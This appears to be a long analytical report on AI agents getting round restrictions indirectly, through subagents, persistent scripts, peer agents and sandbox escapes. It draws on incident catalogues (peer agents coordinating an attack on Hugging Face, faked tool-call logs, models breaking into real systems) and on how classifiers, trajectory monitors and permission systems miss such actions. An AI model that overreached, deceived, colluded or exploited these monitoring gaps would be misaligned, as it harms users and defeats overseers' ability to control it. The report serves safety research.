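METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, found 18 of them in its own capability tests, 21 in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other 2 anonymously. METR left out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It believes that most of the 24 cases published by Anthropic and OpenAI happened in real use.

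Each case has one score for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope (overreach) and another for the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions (deception). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives breaking out of a sandbox and circumventing a safeguard as examples of overreach. Its examples of deception include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing an approach that lowers the risk of getting caught. In the checkout test, an orchestrator would score for overreach if it knowingly had the subagent edit the locked file, and also for deception if it then hid the edit.

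Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each case within its tier, including seven cases from its own system card.

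In 25 of the 44 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Its *Progress Report* adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. OpenAI similarly describes agents fixated on their tasks.

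The scales do not record how an agent carried out a forbidden action, so an agent that escapes a sandbox with a script could get the same score as one that uses a forbidden tool directly. The 44 cases in the catalogue may therefore not all be indirect violations. The catalogue also excludes accidents, such as the subagent's edit to tax.py.

The figure of 25 out of 44 can't be read as a rate of deception. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and picked the most interesting after a quick review, which probably favoured the deceptive ones. Almost half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards, possibly only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR first collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the companies that took part could redact non-public information or withdraw without public notice.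 METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

### Cases that users posted on X

The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the source of the Gemini case, gets its evidence from users instead of companies. News accounts differ on how many transcripts it covered. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives "over 18,000 transcripts", but the study's own figure is 183,420.

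"Transcripts" is a loose term for this evidence, which came from posts on X. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI alongside scheming or a shocked reaction, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap model, told to keep borderline cases, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

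Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for posts with clear but partial evidence, minor behaviour or somewhat doubtful credibility. Raising the threshold by one point would leave 182 incidents. Opus 4.6 read the posts much as people would, although this does not show that the posts were true. On a sample of 52, its agreement with the consensus of two expert reviewers was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70.

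The study sorts its examples by type of scheming, but some descriptions are detailed enough to also sort by how the agent reached the forbidden result. It is reasonable to count a case if the agent was under a stated limit and reached the forbidden result through a different tool, persistent code, another agent, or another agent's account. The study's main table of examples describes 26 different incidents, and five of them meet this rule.

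| Limit on the agent | What the agent reportedly did | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A block on deleting files | Deleted them in a way that nothing blocked | Different tool or command |
| The free-tier limits of an app | Wrote a paid subscription straight into the app's database | Different tool |
| Read-only access to a project's files | Edited a workflow file to give itself write access | Persistent code |
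| Loss of its access to Discord, a chat service | Took over another agent's account and kept posting | Another agent's account |
| Plan-only mode | Started a second agent that could write files | Another agent |

Two more cases are borderline. OpenAI's Codex recognised that it was in a read-only sandbox, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file, but the description doesn't explain how. In the other case, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video. When Gemini refused, Claude Code told it that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Claude Code deceived Gemini to get the transcript, much as a person might deceive an innocent agent, but Gemini's refusal was not a rule that Claude Code had to follow.

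The researchers chose these 26 incidents to illustrate particular behaviours, so the five indirect violations among them can't be used to estimate how common such violations are among the 698. Across those five, users reported each of the main routes at least once.

The study links to the post behind the Gemini case but doesn't reproduce the screenshot. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. Opus 4.6 made that judgement from the post alone. The researchers mention contacting the people who post such reports only as a further check that some uses of the data might need, so they are right to say "reportedly" when describing the case.

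Much of the worst damage in the study involved no workaround. Claude Code destroyed a company's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions, with one command. Google's Antigravity, a coding program, misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's entire drive. Both agents apparently used access they already had, so safeguards against indirect violations alone would not have prevented either case. The researchers think misunderstanding may explain the damage better than scheming does.

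### Agents that worked through peers

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, and was told not to use any other method. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into real systems that were not part of the test.

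METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store and discovered that they could leave messages there. Applying Miller's topology-only bound would have revealed this risk.

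Unlike subagents, these agents were peers. None had started another, and nobody had put one in charge. One agent still sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, METR found 9 that had received work originating with this agent.

The coordinator could not compel other agents, so it appointed recruiters to find those that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to take part in experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. When some recruits hesitated, other agents pressed them to keep their promises. The coordinator's authority came from other agents' willingness to help it, so no list of permissions would have shown it, whereas an orchestrator's authority over a subagent is fairly easy to see in the harness's settings.

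Agents on the board also used persistent code to act after their own runs had ended. The system shut each agent down once it submitted an answer, so no agent could watch the scorer at work. Some agents therefore left scripts behind to report on the scorer to the board, though this did not help them with their own tasks. One script revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents built on that discovery.

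Blame depends partly on whether the attackers were following orders. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Most therefore do not resemble the nurse in the poisoning case, who did not know what she was carrying. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Under the Australian provision's standard, a reviewer could count the violation against both the agent that gave an assignment and the agent that carried it out.

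The classification is tentative because METR did not have time to check it in detail. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, so some may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions.

The agents sometimes asked each other for permission. One found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and requested the board's consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The veto prevented some harm, but the board's consent would not have authorized the email, since no agent on the board was entitled to approve it. Very few agents thought of asking a person. When METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the misconduct, it found between three and six, and none of them did so.

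These findings weaken OpenAI's case for using its newest model as a monitor. In March, the researcher could reasonably argue that agents obsessed with their own tasks had little reason to protect one another. Four months later, agents were sacrificing their own tasks to help their peers. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a monitor would cover for the agents it reviews, though it does not show that one would.

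METR saw a milder form of the problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that even the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the board had approved the change.

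The logs were not fully reliable either. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agent had faked, so the record showed one command while something else happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries. Still, the faking went further than anything in METR's catalogue. Investigators who rely on the harness's log of tool calls have to assume that agents cannot alter it, but some agents in this incident could.

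### Incidents with a single Claude instance

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours and using a single Claude instance. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence.

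A single agent can still act indirectly, through code that runs on other people's machines. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The ExploitGym agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw, but Mythos 5's instructions never stated which systems were in scope, so it is less clear which rule it broke.

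In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 responded less to clues that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

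Thousands of OpenAI's agents shared a software store, while each Claude instance worked in isolation and had no other agents to recruit. This evidence therefore doesn't show that Claude is less inclined than OpenAI's models to work through other agents.

Anthropic's search for further incidents did not specifically look for indirect violations. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group that also had internet access, including the run behind the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other incident as severe as the four. The scan for internet access could easily have missed a subagent that edited a forbidden file on the same machine, because the edit need not involve an internet address.

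Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July 2026 it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly said that its surroundings were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that Claude had acted recklessly. It now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. The same caution applies to the quotations from agents' reasoning in METR's investigation and in many of the posts on X.

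In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change reflects reckless behaviour in general rather than evidence about subagents or scripts.

### Opportunities, unnoticed cases and growth

The number of indirect violations that reach a public report depends on four things:

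reported cases = opportunities × violation rate × share noticed × share reported

None of the large collections records the number of opportunities, meaning runs in which a restriction blocks the agent and another route is open. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's monitor reviewed 20 million trajectories and that 500 of its alerts were real workarounds. If one trajectory in 1,000 offered an opportunity, there were 20,000 opportunities, and agents violated the restriction in 2.5% of them. If only one in 20,000 did, there were 1,000 opportunities and the violation rate was 50%. A small number of alerts is therefore compatible with the high rates in CircumEval, where every run contained a lock.

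A few smaller sources give the total number of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 test runs from July 2026 and found that agents had acted outside the permitted scope in 10 of them. This happened in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5's rate of 21% is about 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs, and most of the 19 out-of-scope actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The institute counted both direct and indirect actions.

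METR's investigation found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined in. This rate covers only agents that clearly had the opportunity to take part. But they were reading the same messages and responding to each other, so the result is closer to a single observation of a group than to 533 independent observations.

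People are probably less likely to notice a forbidden action when an agent carries it out indirectly. A user who watches an agent ignore a command to stop can post a screenshot within minutes, but a subagent's edit may never appear in the main conversation, and a scheduled job may run days later. Posts on X are therefore likely to under-represent indirect actions. They also over-represent programmers and AI enthusiasts, and leave out professionals whose employers forbid them to share transcripts.

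Developers and testers miss cases too. According to Scientific American, UK AISI had no purpose-built system for watching its tests as they ran. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of the August report.

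The same formula shows why reports can rise even if agents aren't getting worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general only 1.3-fold, so more complaining doesn't fully explain the increase. But neither comparison accounts for how much people used agents, and several new coding models and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came out during those five months. If opportunities for violations tripled and users became 1.7 times as likely to notice and post about them, reports would rise about 5.1-fold with no change in the violation rate. The researchers list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes.

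To tell a trend in behaviour from growth in use, researchers need to give different models the same opportunity. Anthropic did this by recreating the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement on this scenario, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

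## Automated reviewers that watch delegated work

In many of these incidents, people learned only afterwards what an agent had done. Some coding programs now use a second model to decide whether a risky action may run. Anthropic introduced such a reviewer, called auto mode, for Claude Code in March 2026. It also checks the work that an orchestrator gives to subagents.

By default, Claude Code had asked the user before each command or edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that some turned the prompts off. Auto mode is meant mostly for those users. Its main targets are honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such actions, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server.

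### Which actions reach the reviewer

Auto mode applies the user's permission rules first. It then allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It also allows most edits to files inside the project, which the developer can inspect later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to start a subagent go to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. Many users have broad rules that allow, for example, any Python script. Auto mode suspends these rules, because otherwise the most powerful commands would run without the classifier checking them.

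Suppose the developer in the shop has only asked the agent, in conversation, to leave tax.py alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats such a request as a reason to block matching actions. It checks a script that rewrites tax.py, but not an edit made with the ordinary edit tool, because the file is inside the project. A deny rule stops the edit tool but not the script, so using both would protect the developer better. A deny rule also lasts longer, because the harness shortens long conversations and may drop her request.

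*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests to manage software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier did not review. Auto mode as a whole let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

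Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, missing 92.9% of unauthorised actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record the system's state. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so 81% is a poor estimate for everyday work. Their finding about file edits applies more widely because it follows from auto mode's design.

### The two-stage classifier

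The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and by November the default was Claude Sonnet 5.

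In the March version, both stages received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removed the results because instructions planted by outsiders usually enter through them. A separate probe scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

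Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It caught fewer overeager actions when it was also given the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when given only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because of this restricted view, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some more context, including the project's instruction file, so a prohibition in that file can reach the classifier as well as the agent.

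### Judging a script by what it will do

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect rather than the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script's contents, which it can read in the earlier tool call. It treats a chain of commands as one action. The default rules also cover some persistent code, such as scheduled jobs, and changes to the agent's own permissions.

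This works less well for a script that was already in the project. The agent can read the file, but the classifier can't see its contents because they come back as a tool result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tests this case with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

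Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with their own reviewer, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records its effects. A model compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model flags a mismatch. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper also blocked fewer of the safe twins than auto mode did (2.0% versus 3.9%), so the reduction in harm did not come from blocking more tasks of every kind.

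The agent in both tests was GLM-5.3-Flash, and both reviewers used GPT-5.6 Luna instead of the Claude model that normally runs auto mode's classifier. The 62.7% figure might therefore differ in ordinary use. The comparison is still fair because the agent and the reviewing model stayed the same while the evidence changed.

In a further experiment, outside Claude Code, the reviewing model blocked far fewer safe tasks when it could observe a command's effects. When it had to predict the effects from the files the command referred to, only 3.9% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, apparently because it blocked whatever it was unsure about. When it could observe the effects, 7.8% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 1.0% of the twins.

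Caper can undo changes only inside its isolated copy, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. A script that delays its damage could also pass the trial run. None of the tasks involved delegation.

### The two checks around a subagent

A subagent receives the orchestrator's brief in place of a user message. A classifier that reads only the subagent's conversation will therefore treat everything in the brief as the user's request. An orchestrator could make its own idea look like a user instruction by delegating it. The compiler at Tymshare had a similar problem because it could not separate its two sources of access.

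Auto mode checks the brief before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user said and refuse the delegation. While the subagent works, auto mode reviews its actions in the same way as the orchestrator's and ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's definition.

The second check happens when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because a subagent with a harmless brief may have read planted instructions while working. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the top of the subagent's report but still delivers the report. It does not reverse any of the subagent's actions. The warning goes to the orchestrator, which is little help to the user if the orchestrator requested the forbidden action.

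In the shop example, the outgoing check should work best against a blatant workaround. If the orchestrator asked a subagent to edit tax.py, the classifier would have both the developer's prohibition and a brief that contradicted it. An accidental violation is much harder to catch. The brief asks only for a passing test, which is what the developer wanted, and the classifier doesn't review the subagent's edit to tax.py because the file is inside the project. The returning check is the first that could detect the edit, but it runs after the file has changed, and it would need access to the developer's prohibition to identify the edit as a violation.

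Anthropic has since extended the review to messages that agents send one another through Claude Code's messaging tool. Agents can also communicate through a shared notes file. If the file is inside the project, the classifier does not review what they write there, because it counts as an ordinary edit.

Checks on delegated work also depend on the harness applying them every time. METR (2026) reported that an outside tester had found a bug that temporarily left subagent calls inside Anthropic unmonitored.

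### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions: real tool calls from its employees' sessions, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, and synthetic attempts to steal data.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
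| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. Without it, the classifier would block about 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 40. But the second stage also reverses some correct blocks, so more dangerous actions get through.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for indirect violations because it comes from real agents that exceeded their instructions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases, about 9 of which were missed. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. With the same rate in 1,000 cases, the interval would run from about 15% to 19%.

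The interval accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic found the cases. Someone had noticed each of the 52 actions, so the set could not include, for example, a subagent's unnoticed edit to a forbidden file.

Anthropic gave no separate figure for delegated actions, and 52 cases would have been too few to produce a useful one. If five of them had involved subagents and the classifier had caught all five, the upper limit on its miss rate would still have been about 43%.

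In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Delegation could make this mistake more common, because the orchestrator rewrites the user's request as a brief, which may sound broader than the original.

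An agent can also try again after a refusal. The harness tells it to look for a safer approach and not to evade the block, but CircumEval showed how often agents respond to a locked file by finding another route. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 43%

The real figure is probably lower, since the classifier can see the earlier attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode starts asking the user again. The March version ended the run if no user was available. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in an unattended run kept working after reaching the limit, but the blocked action still did not execute.

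### Later tests of auto mode

Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares it with the manual approval it replaced. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

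These results are strong evidence that auto mode is safer than a distracted user. They are weaker evidence about indirect violations, because the danger was visible in the text of a single command. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of the manually approved sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they used each mode for.

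Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. The improvement also held on attacks that Anthropic had not seen, which suggests that Anthropic had not just patched particular examples.

Neither the original results nor these later ones give a miss rate for the outgoing or returning check, so developers cannot tell from them how often the checks succeed.

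### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a comparable reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Auto-review is a separate agent running GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it relies much more on the sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and Auto-review examines only its requests to act outside.

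In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because the two companies used different cases and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm inside the sandbox without Auto-review checking it. In the shop, tax.py would normally be inside the sandbox, so Auto-review would check neither the orchestrator's edit nor a subagent's.

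### OpenAI's monitor for whole trajectories

A reviewer that judges one action at a time may also miss a plan spread over many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on a problem for days or longer. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

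In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it follow the benchmark's instructions, and did so. In another case, a series of steps that each looked acceptable served a goal that a safeguard had already blocked.

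OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor OpenAI described in March could only report what an agent had done. The new one can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether it should continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a run went on.

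To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It then restored limited access. By the time of the report, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

The replay test is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a false-negative rate. OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor the number of misaligned actions. It also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because of randomness and imperfections in the recreated situations. Some runs may therefore have contained nothing for the monitor to catch.

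In one of the actions the monitor missed, the model needed a command-line tool for managing projects and started a second Codex session inside its own to reach it. It gave that session broader permissions than the job required. OpenAI classed this as low severity, which is reasonable if the second agent did only what the first one needed. But the first agent had no good reason to create a less restricted agent, and doing so would be much more serious if it were trying to do something its own restrictions prevented.

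### Comparing the points of review

The three kinds of reviewer differ in what they can see, when they can intervene and what they cost.

| Point of review | What the reviewer can see | When it can intervene | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | The proposed action and some of what led to it | Before the action runs | A delay at every reviewed action |
| Handoff | The brief, then the subagent's actions and report | Before the subagent starts, or after it has finished | Two checks for each delegation |
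| Whole trajectory | The sequence of actions so far | During the run, once a pattern appears | Repeated reading of a long record, and pauses for the user |

The categories overlap. Auto mode's classifier decides about one action at a time, but it also reads earlier tool calls, so it can connect a script with the command that runs it. A trajectory monitor assesses what the agent is working towards across the whole sequence of actions.

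The main advantage of reviewing single actions is that the reviewer can intervene before the harm happens. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but competitors had already copied the technique, so a monitor that recognised the plan a few minutes after the upload would have been too late. However, a reviewer that intervenes early has less evidence and will stop more harmless work. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a choice between blocking a risky change when the agent makes it and waiting until the agent runs or publishes it. If the reviewer waited in the case of the shop's altered release script, it would see the harm more clearly but have only one chance to prevent it.

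Seeing more also costs more. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each adding 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and a monitor rereads the whole record after every step. It would read

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) ≈ 250 million tokens

If the reviewer checked only every 50 steps, it would read about 5 million tokens, but the agent could take up to 49 more steps before the next check. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work of rereading but does not eliminate it. According to Apollo Research, a monitor needs the full context to judge an action well, but too much information makes it slower, more expensive and more vulnerable to planted instructions.

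Reviewing single actions can be fairly fast and cheap, even when the reviewer sees the command's observed effects. On SABER, a safety benchmark of development requests that can lead to harm, Caper's reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and running the command in isolation added about half a second if the reviewer allowed it. Each task cost 1.9 cents, compared with 1.7 cents for the same reviewer without the observed effects. A handoff check runs less often, but the check when a subagent returns has to read everything the subagent did, so it costs more the longer the subagent works.

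GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes reviewing transcripts only after a run has ended. This adds no delay to the agent's work and lets the reviewer consider the final outcome, but it comes too late to prevent a forbidden action.

A monitor with a broader view does not always catch more. The trajectory monitor missed the nested Codex session, even though a single, recognisable command started it. By default, auto mode's classifier is supposed to block the launch of an agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox. Such a rule is easy to apply if the command reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found one user's settings file that automatically approved starting a second, unrestricted Codex session, so Auto-review would never have checked that command.

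## Permission systems that follow a task from agent to agent

A reviewer can stop an agent from starting a less restricted one only if the reviewer sees the request and judges it correctly. A permission system can prevent this without such judgement by giving each new agent no more access than the agent that started it has.

### Narrowing permissions at each step

The basic rule is that a subagent should hold only the permissions its task requires, and never more than its parent, the agent that started it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at every delegation and checking them again before every privileged action. If P stands for a set of permissions,

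P(subagent) = P(parent) ∩ P(task)

where ∩ keeps only the permissions that both sets contain. A program outside the model has to apply this formula, because an agent could otherwise grant its subagent anything.

Suppose the orchestrator in the shop is allowed to edit checkout.py but not tax.py. It starts a repair subagent, which starts a messenger subagent to ask the accountant a question.

| Agent | Permissions its task calls for | Permissions it receives |
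|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read the project, edit checkout.py, run tests | All three |
| Repair subagent | Read the project, edit checkout.py, edit tax.py, run tests | Read the project, edit checkout.py, run tests |
| Messenger subagent | Read the project, email the accountant | Read the project |

The rule keeps the repair subagent out of tax.py even if nobody told it about the prohibition, so it prevents accidents as well as deliberate workarounds. But it also stops the messenger from asking the accountant to approve the change, even though the developer would want it to ask. She could give the orchestrator and the repair subagent permission to send email, but they would then hold a permission they need only to pass it on. In a large team, the orchestrator would have to hold every permission that any specialist might need.

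*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design, allows an exception if an independent authority explicitly grants the extra permission. The developer could then let the messenger email the accountant without giving the other agents that power. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may grant to others, and an outside verifier for agents that can't judge a transfer themselves. Any such exception lets the orchestrator cause an email that it has no permission to send, so the grant should be narrow, such as one message to one address.

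It is also hard to know in advance what a task will require, and an agent's choice of tools is a poor guide. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

### What current coding agents pass on

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, in October 2026. Each ran GPT-6.1 Sol in three permission modes. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. No subagent gained permission, as half of the rule requires, but none had less than its parent either. Occasional exceptions are possible, because each product had only five runs in each mode and the lower Wilson limit for five out of five is about 57%.

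Developers who build their own multi-agent systems have to narrow permissions themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do not do this by default. Neither do the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product in this area, but they name specific versions, so anyone can check their claims.

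Narrowing permissions also achieves little if it removes one tool and leaves another route to the same result. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and worked out which agents or people could bring each one about. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool. The agent could still reach the same 537 outcomes as in the normal build mode, because it kept its shell and could delegate. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

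*Ring-0 by Default* found the same gap with a real model. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but the model used the shell to write the file there in all five runs. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

### How Bounded Agents narrows and checks permissions

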